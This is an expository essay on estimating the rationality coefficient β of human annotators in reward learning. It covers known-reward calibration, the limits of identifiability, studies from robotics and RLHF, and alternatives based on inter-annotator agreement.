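# When Human Rationality Cannot Practically Be Calibrated on Tasks with Known Rewards

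## What it means to calibrate a person's rationality

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns its goal from people's choices instead of following one written by a programmer. Writing the goal down is often hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a self-driving car. Nobody has a formula for everything these machines should do, but most people can look at two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. Developers train chatbots in much the same way. An annotator, the person who supplies the choices, reads two answers and marks the one they prefer. From many such marks, the system learns a reward, a number that represents how good an answer is.

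People sometimes choose wrongly because they misread, get bored or press the wrong key. A system that learns preferences from choices will learn these mistakes too if it assumes every choice is correct, and it will learn very little if it treats every choice as close to random. It therefore needs an estimate of how reliably a given person picks the option they value more. Researchers can estimate this by giving the person tasks whose rewards they already know and measuring how often the person chooses well. This is called known-reward calibration, and it produces a number called the rationality coefficient, written β. "Rationality" here means only how closely a person's choices follow a reward, not whether the person is sensible.

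### The choice rule

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, use fruit as their example. Suppose an apple is worth 8 to someone and a banana is worth 2. The reward gap between them, Δ, is 6. Asked to choose, the person will probably take the apple, though not with certainty. The standard model of how likely they are to do so is the noisy-rational rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

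P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Take a gap of 1. With β = 0 the probability is exactly one half, so the person might as well toss a coin. With β = 1 they choose the better option about 73% of the time. With β = 10 they get it wrong roughly once in 22,000 choices.

The size of the gap matters as much as β. A person with β = 1 would take the banana about once in 400 tries if the apple were 6 points better, but 38% of the time if it were only half a point better. The model is intuitively appealing mostly because it predicts more errors when the options are close in value.

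Several arguments lead to this formula. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a person who perceives each option's value with random noise and takes whichever looks best. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Boltzmann rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from someone who settles for options that are good enough on average. The description that assumes the least else about their choices is again the Boltzmann rule, and β falls as the shortfall they tolerate grows. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that with three or more options, the exponential form follows if better options are always likelier and the odds between any two depend only on their reward gap, regardless of the other options. Annotators usually face only two options, and in that case this last argument no longer singles out the exponential.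 For pairwise comparisons, the rule is therefore a reasonable convention supported by some good arguments, but other S-shaped curves would also work.

Kaufmann and colleagues mention another model of error, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. In it, the annotator follows the rule (with no adjustable β) 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. The annotator therefore errs at least 5% of the time, however obvious the question, whereas under the rule with β, errors approach zero as the gap widens. Neither model accounts for consistent bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual reading of β treats departures from the reward as uniform noise, which leaves no room for systematic bias. For example, a low β is a bad description of an annotator who always prefers the longer answer, because that annotator is very predictable.

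Every system that uses the rule has some value of β, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier work which omitted β had in effect set it to 1.

### Why choices alone cannot fix β

β and Δ enter the rule only as a product, and this causes the main difficulty. Go back to the fruit and let β be 0.2. The product is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the person takes the apple 77% of the time. Now halve every reward, so that the apple is worth 4 and the banana 1, and double β to 0.4. The product is still 1.2 and the prediction is still 77%. The first description fits someone who likes apples a great deal and shops distractedly. The second fits someone who pays more attention and cares less. Their choices look the same, and a thousand further choices would only pin down the 77% more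 exactly.

Pitis concludes that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward, and that any claim about the "right" value of β has no meaning until someone fixes that scale. β has a unit, so a β of 0.7 with rewards measured in dollars equals a β of 0.007 with rewards measured in cents.

Ambiguity about the scale of a person's rewards sometimes doesn't matter. It doesn't affect a system that only has to find one person's favourite fruit, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which fruit is the favourite. It does matter when the system pools answers from people who differ in reliability, or when it has to weigh the learned reward against something with its own scale, such as the time or money spent asking another question.

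One option is to fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights that make up a person's reward to be non-negative and add up to one. If the comparisons vary enough to involve all the weights independently, the person's choices then determine both the weights and the level of noise. Ghosal and colleagues similarly give every reward in their experiments the same overall length. Kaufmann and colleagues write that estimating β requires a calibration reward because β is otherwise not identifiable. This is slightly too strong, since a convention of this kind also yields a value for β. But the convention treats everybody as caring equally strongly overall, so it gives the distracted apple-lover and the attentive, nearly indifferent shopper the same β. Whether that is acceptable depends on how β will be used.

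The trouble gets worse if reliability can vary from one question to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a model in which each pair of options has its own attention multiplier, which plays the role of β, and its own default, a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with reward. In that model, any reward can account for any set of choice frequencies. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana 80% of the time, which in log-odds is ln(4), or about 1.39. One could claim that this person actually values the banana more, by 1 point, with an attention multiplier of 1, and that a default pull of 2.39 towards the apple explains the choices, since 2.39 − 1 = 1.39. Setting all the defaults to zero rules out this explanation, but as long as the multipliers remain free, every reward that puts each pair in the right order still fits, whatever the sizes of the gaps,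 and more data of the same passive kind does not help.

### How a known reward breaks the tie

If the researcher knows Δ, only β is left to find. Turning the rule around gives

β = ln(P / (1 − P)) / Δ

where P is the probability that the person picks the better option. Freedman and colleagues prove a version of this. From the choice probability alone, β is recoverable up to an unknown scale factor, and if the gap is known, β follows directly. Their result has a useful half-measure in it. When several people share the same rewards and answer the same pair, their estimates all carry the same unknown factor, so it is possible to learn that one person's β is twice another's without knowing Δ at all.

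They also try the formula on a case where the truth is known, using medical tests in place of people. From published figures on how often each kind of COVID-19 test detects an infection, they calculate a β of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory RT-PCR test. On a gap of 1, tests with those values would be right about 59%, 79% and 93% of the time.

With a person, the researcher has to create the known reward. The procedure that Ghosal and colleagues set out goes like this:

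1. State a reward. The researcher gives the person a way of scoring the options and asks them to choose by that score, whatever their own tastes. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues the screen showed how many points each colour of tile in a grid was worth, and participants judged which of two paths across the grid did better.
2. Collect choices. Because the researcher wrote the scoring rule, they can work out Δ for every question.
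3. Find the β that makes the observed choices most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate.
4. Carry that β over to the target task, where the reward is unknown, and use it to interpret the person's choices there.

In step 3, the researcher finds the β that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities the rule assigns to the person's answers, right and wrong. At that β, the number of right answers the rule predicts matches the number the person gave, when each question is weighted by its gap. Questions with a gap of zero don't affect the estimate, because the rule predicts a coin toss for them at every β.

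Here is the simplest case. A person answers 20 questions, each with a gap of 2, and gets 16 right. Their success rate is 0.8, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and

β = ln(4) / 2 ≈ 0.69

The neighbouring values fit less well. The rule would predict between 17 and 18 right answers if β were 1, and about 13 if it were 0.3. Extreme scores give awkward estimates. Somebody who answered all 20 correctly would get an infinite β, and somebody who got 10 or fewer right would get zero, because the model does not allow negative values. The estimate of 0.69 is also quite uncertain because it is based on only 20 answers.

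In step 4, the same person prefers option C to option D in 14 of 20 cases on the target task. The log-odds are ln(14/6), about 0.85, and dividing by β = 0.69 gives an estimated reward gap of 1.2. Assuming β = 1 would have given a gap of 0.85, and assuming β = 0.35 would have given 2.4. The estimated gap is inversely proportional to β, so setting β too high makes the learned reward too small, and vice versa.

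The β of 1.2 depends on the unit of the calibration reward, which was points. This is harmless in the grid study, because the reward to be learned is also a set of points for tile colours, on the same scale. But if the calibration task pays in points and the target task is to judge, say, which of two letters of condolence is kinder, there is no obvious way to convert points into units of kindness. β may then fail to carry over even if the person is equally careful in both tasks. This difficulty seems underrated.

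### What the procedure takes for granted

This kind of calibration depends on four assumptions. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Calibration requires a suitable task, and the β measured on it has to transfer to the target task. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume one can "incept" a reward into somebody's head, that the approach favours simplicity over practicality, and that although similar calibration has worked with people in a driving simulator, it may be difficult in other settings. Even a well-designed substitute may require different abilities from the target task. Adding up points for coloured tiles is mostly arithmetic and attention, and a person can be good at both and still be a poor judge of letters.

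The researcher must also be able to collect enough answers from each person. Three calibration answers are too few, even with a perfect task and a perfectly steady annotator. Twenty questions each is a small burden for a handful of volunteers, but for a pool of 10,000 annotators it means collecting 200,000 answers before they start the work they were hired for.

The person's β also has to stay the same after it is measured. An estimate made when an annotator is fresh on Monday morning may be accurate then but wrong by Friday afternoon, because the annotator is tired or has improved with a week of practice. Asking more calibration questions on Monday would only make the estimate of Monday's β more precise.

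Finally, the person has to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. If someone concentrates during calibration and coasts afterwards, calibration will give them a β that is too high for the work that follows. This failure is harder to notice than the others because every calibration answer comes from a person being tested. Even many steady answers on a task that closely resembles the real one would not reveal the problem.

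## The case for calibrating on known rewards

The case for calibration is that a measured β is better than a guessed one. The evidence comes mainly from a few studies in robotics and reward learning published between 2019 and 2023, and many of the people in them are simulated. The evidence is strongest where people make many mistakes and where the system must choose what kind of question to ask next.

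### Fitting β to simulated people

In the main experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, a simulated person gives feedback about paths across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward assigns points to each of four colours. The feedback can be a demonstration, in which the person steers across the grid, or a comparison, in which they pick the better of two paths. It can also be an emergency stop, in which they see the path a robot plans to take and choose where it should halt.

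Calibration consists of five questions on each of four randomly chosen rewards, for a total of 20 answers. The system then estimates an unknown reward from five answers about it. The researchers ran this step with the fitted β, the default β of 1, and the true β, which they had set themselves. They scored the results by regret, which is 0 if acting on the estimated reward earns as much as acting on the true one, and 1 if it earns no more than moving at random.

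When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Twenty comparisons with a gap of 2, as in the earlier worked example, would not usually get that close. The fit was probably this precise because paths across the grid can differ by many more than 2 points, and a wide gap makes each of a noisy person's answers more informative about β. The experiment also makes calibration look a little better than it would with real people, because the simulated person follows the rule exactly and keeps the same β for every reward.

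### Why overestimating β does more harm

The default raised regret mainly when it overstated the person's reliability, and hardly at all when the person was more reliable than it implied. Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this.

If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the system assumes, so assuming a β that is far too low does not push the system towards a wrong answer. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with an assumed β of zero every reward fits equally well and the system learns nothing.

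Next, they show that the system becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At zero, it keeps its initial beliefs. At very large values, it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was the best available. Their proof covers the two ends of this range for a single choice.

The last proposition concerns a person who mistakenly picks the worse option and gives up Δ points by doing so. Under the true reward, the rule gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂Δ), where β̂ is the system's assumed value of β. This bound shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows, so a single mistake counts more strongly against the true reward when the assumed β is higher.

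The fruit example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the system considers only two possibilities, that the apple is worth 2 points more than the banana or that it is worth 2 points less, and treats them as equally likely at first. The person prefers the apple but picks the banana by accident. If the system assumes a β of 0.1, it still gives the truth a 45% chance. That falls to 12% with an assumed β of 1, and to about one in 22,000 with an assumed β of 5. Later answers can outweigh the mistake, but if the system gets only five answers, there may not be enough of them.

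The asymmetry depends on the fixed overall length of the rewards in these experiments. If the system could rescale the reward, it could offset a β ten times too high by making every gap in reward ten times smaller, and the best course of action would stay the same. The prior rules out this adjustment by fixing the length, so the excess β leads to misplaced confidence about which colours are worth more than others. The finding that overestimating β is worse therefore applies to learners whose prior constrains the scale of the reward, and may not hold for other learners.

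The effect of setting β too low also depends on what one measures. When Ghosal and colleagues scored the learned reward by its numerical distance from the true one, instead of by the behaviour it produced, a default that was too low did cause extra error. They advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available. That is sensible if only the system's behaviour matters, but less so if someone needs the reward values themselves.

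### When the mistakes are not random

Real people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and one might expect β to be useless for these. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated people three kinds of bias:

- A myopic person discounts later rewards too steeply.
- A person with extremal bias attends to the most intense moment of a path and neglects the rest.
- An optimistic person believes that good outcomes are likelier than they are, and a pessimistic one believes the reverse.

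Apart from the bias, each simulated person had a β of 1, the same as the default. If fitting β helped, it was because a different value partly made up for the bias.

Fitting β helped with demonstrations from myopic and extremal people, though the result often still fell well short of what a perfect model of the bias could achieve. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 under the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the perfect model. Gains were similar in a small driving simulation. Fitting did not help with optimism, where the best-fitting β varied a good deal between rewards. It also fell short when many different rewards explained the biased behaviour about equally well, which happened with extreme myopia even though the noisy-rational rule described the behaviour closely.

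One of their checks complicates the argument for calibration. They repeated the myopia experiment with other default values of β, and the advantage of fitting β was smaller with a default of 0.5 than with the original default of 1, and larger with a default of 5. Some of the benefit of calibration in these experiments therefore comes from not assuming too high a β, and a researcher could get that part without calibrating, by guessing lower.

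### Seven people on a grid

Ghosal and colleagues then ran the procedure with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To test the method on each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's answers on the other four and used that β to infer the fifth, for a total of 35 tests.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. The comparisons were easy because participants had unlimited time and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour.

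Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the system could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers report their averages and error bars over all 35 tests, but five tests on one person are not independent. If the significance tests treat them as independent, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chatbot annotators usually provide comparisons, so the comparison result means that the case for calibrating them depends on an analogy with difficult demonstrations. Calibration may still help these annotators, since judging two long answers is much harder than adding up tiles.

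### Learning more than one number

β cannot represent a consistent bias, such as a driver's habit of turning the wheel a moment too late. With known answers, a system can try to learn the pattern of the errors instead.

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, did this with 34 people in a driving simulator. Each participant watched 12 prerecorded drives towards a large orange ball and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. The known answers came from a path planner, which computes the best route to the ball from each point, and a controller, which converts that route into a wheel angle.

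MIND MELD is a neural network that learns a short list of numbers describing each person's style of correction. It uses these numbers and the steering around a given moment to predict how far the person's wheel angle is from the planner's, then removes the predicted error. On a drive held out from training, this improved people's labels by 63%. The style numbers also correlated with whether a person oversteered or understeered (−0.69) and whether they reacted late or early (0.70).

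Schrum and colleagues state that they assume people give corrective feedback in a predictable way across tasks, and they take the improvement as a sign that the assumption holds for their purposes. That seems fair for one drive in a simulator after 11 others, but it is an easy test, because the held-out drive is another calibration task of the same kind. The method also needs each task to have one best solution, so somebody who prefers the scenic route would look like a bad driver. The study measured the quality of the labels and left for later work whether a car trained on them drives better.

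In an earlier and more ambitious project, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole planning procedure, the way they turn a goal into actions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, and a system that accounts for this can work out that they wanted to meet the deadline.

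Behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's goal and how they plan. Shah and colleagues, citing a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, explain that any goal fits a person's behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner. They tried two ways around this. The first trains a neural network on tasks with known rewards to learn the planner, then uses that planner to infer unknown rewards. The second uses no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal.

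They tested both on 12 simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. Some were error-free, some had biases such as overconfidence or a weakness for nearby temptations, and half added random noise. The figures below show the reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that a planner earns by acting on what the system inferred.

| Simulated demonstrator | Network assumes no errors | Network assumes noisy-rational choice | Network learns planner from known rewards | Network learns planner without them | Exact planner, no neural network |
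|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Error-free | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Noisy, yields to temptation | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy, overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Known rewards gave the best average, and they made a very large difference for the noisy demonstrator who yields to temptation. The network did better without them for the noisy, overconfident demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that the version without known rewards benefits from starting with imitation of simulated optimal behaviour, since most of the demonstrators are close to optimal.

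They conclude that the gain from learning a person's biases is small next to the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The second row of the table illustrates this, with 98.1% for the exact planner and 86.9% for the network. The comparison holds for demonstrators who make no random mistakes. The exact planner often did terribly with noisy ones, which is why its average is so low.

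The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the accuracy. The network trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before it inferred any unknown ones. No volunteer will supply that many, whereas β needs about 20 answers, which is a good argument for using β even though it is crude. Shah and colleagues also had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular kinds of problem.

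### The uses that need β

Measuring β is most worthwhile when a system has to combine answers of different quality or decide where to get the next one.

Suppose again that either the apple or the banana is better by 1 point. In a careful comparison, where their β is 2, a person says the apple is better. In three hurried answers of another kind, where their β is 0.5, they favour the banana. Each answer shifts the log-odds by β times the gap, so the evidence is 2 for the apple against 1.5 for the banana, and the probability that the apple is better is about 62%. A system that sets β to 1 throughout weights all four answers equally and gives the banana 88%. The same arithmetic applies when the answers come from different people who share the same preferences.

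β also affects which question is worth asking. A demonstration seems bound to tell the system more than a comparison, since the person chooses among all possible paths and not just two. Ghosal and colleagues found that this is true only when the person is fairly reliable. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when the person was equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator wanders among many paths, most of which say little about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison leaves only two options that differ in a useful way. This counts against the common habit of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

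They separated β's two roles, choosing questions and interpreting answers, by giving the system the correct value for one and the default for the other. In one simulation, the person was poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and excellent at comparisons (β = 10). With a default of 1, the system underrated comparisons, and correcting the β used to choose questions mattered most. In another, the default was 10 and the true values were all 1 or lower, with demonstrations the most reliable. The system still mostly asked for demonstrations but gave them far too much weight, so correcting the β used to interpret answers mattered more. An underestimate does little harm when a system interprets answers, but it can lead the system to ask the wrong questions, which limits the advice to err low. The experiments also did not account for the time and effort each kind of question requires of the person.

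Choosing whom to ask requires a β for each person. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied a system that recommends restaurants and can put each question to any of 21 simulated teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. At every step, the system chooses the teacher whose answer should bring its beliefs closest to the truth. This method beat choosing teachers at random, always choosing a teacher with a β of 1, and always choosing the most reliable teacher.

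The last of these results arises because a teacher's mistakes give information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose the system knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A teacher with a β of 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in either case, so their answers barely help distinguish the two. A teacher with a β of 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so twenty or thirty of their answers would usually be enough to tell which gap is correct. In the simulations, the system started with reliable teachers to learn which features of a restaurant were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how good or bad those features were.

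This only works if the system already knows each teacher's β. If the second teacher's true β were 0.25, the same 62% would indicate a gap of 2 instead of 0.5. Barnett and colleagues assume the system knows these values but concede that in reality it may not. Freedman and colleagues, who extended the idea to teachers who charge different fees, call the assumption unrealistic. In their simulations, a system that could choose its teacher learned much more accurate rewards than one assigned a teacher at random, so the β values are worth knowing.

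They also tried to estimate β without a known reward, using simulated teachers with values of 0.01 and 1 and rescaling so that the larger estimate equalled 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they describe as accurate, but its square root is about 0.25, a large error for a teacher whose true β is 0.01. The result suggests that an estimate made this way can tell a careful teacher from a careless one but may not be good enough to infer the size of a reward gap from a teacher's mistakes, which is where calibration has its clearest advantage.

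### What people do in 2025 and 2026

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* still used the default β of 1 in 2025. In its experiments, simulated people choose with a β of 20, while the learner treats β as unknown and fixes it at 1, which at least errs on the low side.

Some annotation projects test people on items with known answers. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, annotators labelled 15 or 30 practice items and moved on to the real work only if they agreed with the correct labels at least 80% of the time. The test resembles known-reward calibration, but it produces a pass or fail result rather than a β. Estimating β would require knowing how much better each correct label is than the alternative, and the labels don't contain that information.

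Some recent work uses "calibration" in a different sense. *PEBS* (2026) deals with raters who use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, some scoring everything high and others bunching their scores together. It estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater and pulls these estimates towards a common value. This corrects how people report their judgements, whereas β concerns how reliably they choose. Another recent paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjusts β according to signs of difficulty, such as the time an annotator spends on a question.

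### Getting a reward into someone's head

Ghosal and colleagues concede that calibration assumes one can "incept" a reward into someone's head, and they say that how to estimate β well in practice remains an open question. Their user study made inception about as easy as it could be. The points stayed on the screen, the interface announced every change of reward, and participants could practise as much as they liked before starting. There is no list of points to display for a quality such as kindness or good taste. For practical use, Ghosal and colleagues suggest instead fitting β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over all the rewards the person might have.

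## The case for doing without a calibration phase

A calibration phase takes time and requires a reward that one person can convey to another. Some systems don't use β, so they don't need a calibration phase. For systems that do, people's ordinary answers may contain enough information to estimate it, and where they don't, a small change to the questions may supply the rest.

### Letting the reward absorb β

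If a system learns from one kind of feedback and treats everyone who gives it as having the same β, it can fix β at 1. If the true β is 0.2, every learned reward is a fifth of its real size and nothing else changes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that when one multiplier applies to every comparison, the true reward times that multiplier fits the choices perfectly.

A reward at the wrong scale still ranks both outcomes and gambles correctly. Freedman and colleagues imagine a system that recommends conferences to a student who values papers on applications at 8, papers on benchmarks at 5 and theory papers at 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are on applications and 20% are on theory, so the average value is 6.6. At another, 20% are on applications and 80% are on benchmarks, so the average is 5.6. Dividing every value by five changes these averages to 1.32 and 1.12, and the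 first conference is still the better choice.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines success in a way that allows for a rescaled reward. Under its definition, a model of how people form preferences is good enough if unlimited data from it would reveal a reward with the same best courses of action as the true one.

All this requires a learner that can scale the reward up or down. In the grid experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, the learner could not do this, which is partly why overestimating β did harm.

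### Where the scale matters again

The scale matters when the system weighs the learned reward against something else. Suppose the conference recommender can ask a professor for advice at a fee of 1 on the student's scale. If the learned reward is a fifth of its real size, the fee looks five times as large relative to the benefits. Freedman and colleagues found that higher fees made their system ask less often and identify the best conference more slowly. Underestimating the reward's scale would have the same effect.

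Chatbot training involves a similar trade-off. Developers usually maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and dividing the reward by five has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by five. They often choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values and looking at the results, which corrects for the reward's scale even if nobody knows it. That seems a good solution when the results are easy to check.

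Mixed sources are harder because a single rescaling cannot correct for two values of β. If a person has a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, setting β to 1 for both makes the reward fitted to the comparisons 100 times larger than the one fitted to the demonstrations.

Differences in β can even reverse a ranking. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, items A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and β differs from pair to pair. The same arithmetic applies if β differs because different people judged each pair. Suppose hurried annotators compare A with B (β = 0.4) and A with C (β = 0.2), while a careful annotator compares B with C (β = 2). The better item wins 60%, 60% and 88% of the time, respectively. The majority is correct for every pair, yet the best-fitting single reward, with C fixed at 0, puts A at about 0.98 and B at about 1.10. B looks better than it is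 because it beats C so often, and collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

A project can prevent this reversal by assigning annotators to pairs at random and comparing all the pairs equally often. Each pair then gets the same mixture of careful and hurried judges. With enough answers the ranking is correct, though the distances between items may still be wrong.

Real data suggest that the misfit can be small. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between the answers of two chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses 15,001 of these votes on 32 models to test whether one score per model could have produced the results. No set of scores could explain 4.2% of the variation between pairs, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. This gives some support to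 setting β to 1 when ranking chatbots. It does not rule out a bias that voters share, because a consistent taste for concise answers, for example, would fit a single score per model perfectly.

A system that mixes sources needs only the ratios between their β values, such as one annotator's β being three times another's. Multiplying every β by the same number changes only the overall scale, which the reward can absorb as before.

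### Ratios from a shared question

The shared-pair result of Freedman and colleagues gives these ratios if the annotators have the same rewards. The proof rescales the rewards so that the worse item has reward 0 and the better one has reward 1. To keep the predictions the same, every annotator's β must be multiplied by the original gap in reward. Since the new gap is 1, an annotator's β is the log-odds that they pick the better item.

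Suppose three annotators pick the better of two items 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Their log-odds are 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. If the true reward gap between the items is 1, these are also their β values. If the gap is 4, their β values are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.55. In both cases the third annotator's β is 5.4 times the first's.

In the simulation of a careful teacher and a near-random one, the rescaling fixed the larger estimate at exactly 1, so nearly all of the mean squared error of 0.061 must come from the near-random teacher. Sampling noise alone could explain it. Sixty-four answers from a teacher who answers almost at random give a standard error of about 0.25 in the log-odds. If the careful teacher's log-odds are near 1, the error in the rescaled β is also about 0.25, or about 0.06 when squared. Halving the standard error would take four times as many answers. That is easy with a simulated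 teacher, but a person who sees the same pair for the tenth time will probably remember their earlier answers.

The method also depends heavily on the assumption that annotators share the same rewards. If two annotators are equally careful but one cares half as much about the difference between the items, the method gives that annotator half the β. Freedman and colleagues mention the alternative of learning each β along with the rewards, but this makes the computation considerably harder.

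### Averaging over the unknown reward

Most annotation projects ask each person many different questions, usually once each. The averaging that Ghosal and colleagues suggest for practical use suits this case. For each candidate β, the system calculates how probable the person's answers would be under each possible reward, weights each probability by how plausible that reward was beforehand, and adds them up. The best estimate is the β with the highest total.

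*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) works through a case in which the average has a neat form. The values of the items follow a bell curve with variance s, so the gap between two random items follows a bell curve with variance 2s. The annotator perceives β times the gap, plus noise from a bell curve with variance 1. This is a close relative of the noisy-rational rule. The chance that the annotator puts a random pair in the right order works out as

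accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(β√(2s)) / π

If √(2s) is 1, a β of 1 gives an accuracy of 75% and a β of 3 gives about 90%. A project can therefore find β from an annotator's average accuracy without knowing the size of any particular gap.

It still has to know which item in each pair is better, which looks like calibration again. But under the same model, agreement between annotators can take the place of accuracy. Two annotators with the same β who err independently agree with probability

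agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(2sβ² / (1 + 2sβ²)) / π

With √(2s) and β both equal to 1, this comes to two-thirds. So if annotators agree on two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs, the project can infer that each annotator is correct about three-quarters of the time, without knowing any of the correct answers.

The unknown scale is now in s. The formulas depend on β only through β√(2s), so if the items are twice as spread out as the project assumed, the true β is half the estimate. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes the general point that a prior alone cannot determine what the choices leave undetermined. This does not affect a system that only compares annotators with one another, since they all judge the same items and therefore share the same s.

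### Judging annotators by their agreement

Statisticians were using agreement between people to estimate their reliability long before reward learning existed. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients, when nobody knew the correct assessments. In outline, the method starts from the doctors' collective verdict on each patient and counts how often each doctor departs from it. It then gives the more reliable doctors more weight, recalculates the verdicts, and repeats the process until the verdicts stop changing.

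Later researchers adapted the idea to comparisons, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. In Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, each annotator answers according to the shared rewards with some probability and according to the reversed rewards otherwise. The method uses gold questions, which have known answers, to get started. HBTL, a 2020 model, gives each annotator their own β in the noisy-rational rule. Shejole and colleagues use the same rule without gold questions and allow β to be negative for someone who reliably picks the worse item.

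The algorithm alternates between updating each annotator's β with the rewards held fixed and updating the rewards with the β values held fixed. It also keeps resetting the rewards to an average of zero and a standard spread, because otherwise the common scale could drift.

Suppose an annotator has answered 20 questions, each with a currently estimated gap of 2, and chose the item with the higher estimate 15 times. Starting from zero, repeated updates move their β to 0.50, then 0.54, and it settles at 0.55. This value is ln(3) / 2, the same as known-reward calibration would give for 15 right answers out of 20, because the method is calibration with the crowd's opinion in place of the known reward.

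Shejole and colleagues tested their model on two sets of real comparisons. In the larger set, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. A model that ignores differences between annotators ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and theirs ordered 79.2%. In the smaller set, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. Crowd-BT did slightly better there, at 70.0%.

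These gains are small. For the faces, this is likely because the dataset's creators had already removed careless workers by checking their answers on gold questions, pairs with a large difference in age. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the methods that estimate β held up well and the simplest methods got much worse. Estimating reliability from agreement therefore looks like a good defence against spammers. The tests scored the final rankings, so they don't show whether the β values were accurate.

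The main weakness of these methods is that annotators can share errors. The two annotators in the earlier example agree on two-thirds of pairs, and each is right three-quarters of the time. If half the variance of their noise were common to both, perhaps because the same confident tone misleads them, they would agree 77% of the time. Because the formula assumes independent errors, it would imply that each is right 83% of the time, when the real figure is still 75%, and it would overestimate β by 73%. Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it for a learner that cannot rescale its reward.

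Shared errors can also make the best annotators look like the worst. If eight out of ten annotators prefer a fluent but false answer and the other two check the facts, the method will rate the two who checked as less reliable. The results on faces may reflect a mild version of this problem. All eight methods in the comparison scored between 78.0% and 79.2%. This is possibly because some people look young for their age to nearly everyone, which no weighting of the judges can correct.

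Some models account for biases that researchers can name in advance. FactorBT, from 2019, includes irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen and estimates how much each annotator responds to them. It can't account for a feature that nobody listed. A calibration phase has a similar limit, since it reveals a shared error only if the calibration tasks provoke it.

### Repeated questions and response times

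A project can also compare a person's answers when they are asked the same question twice. If someone picks one of two items with probability P each time and answers independently, they give the same answer twice with probability P² + (1 − P)². When P is 80%, that is 68%. Conversely, a person who repeats their answer 68% of the time has log-odds of about 1.39 in favor of one item or the other, regardless of which item is really better.

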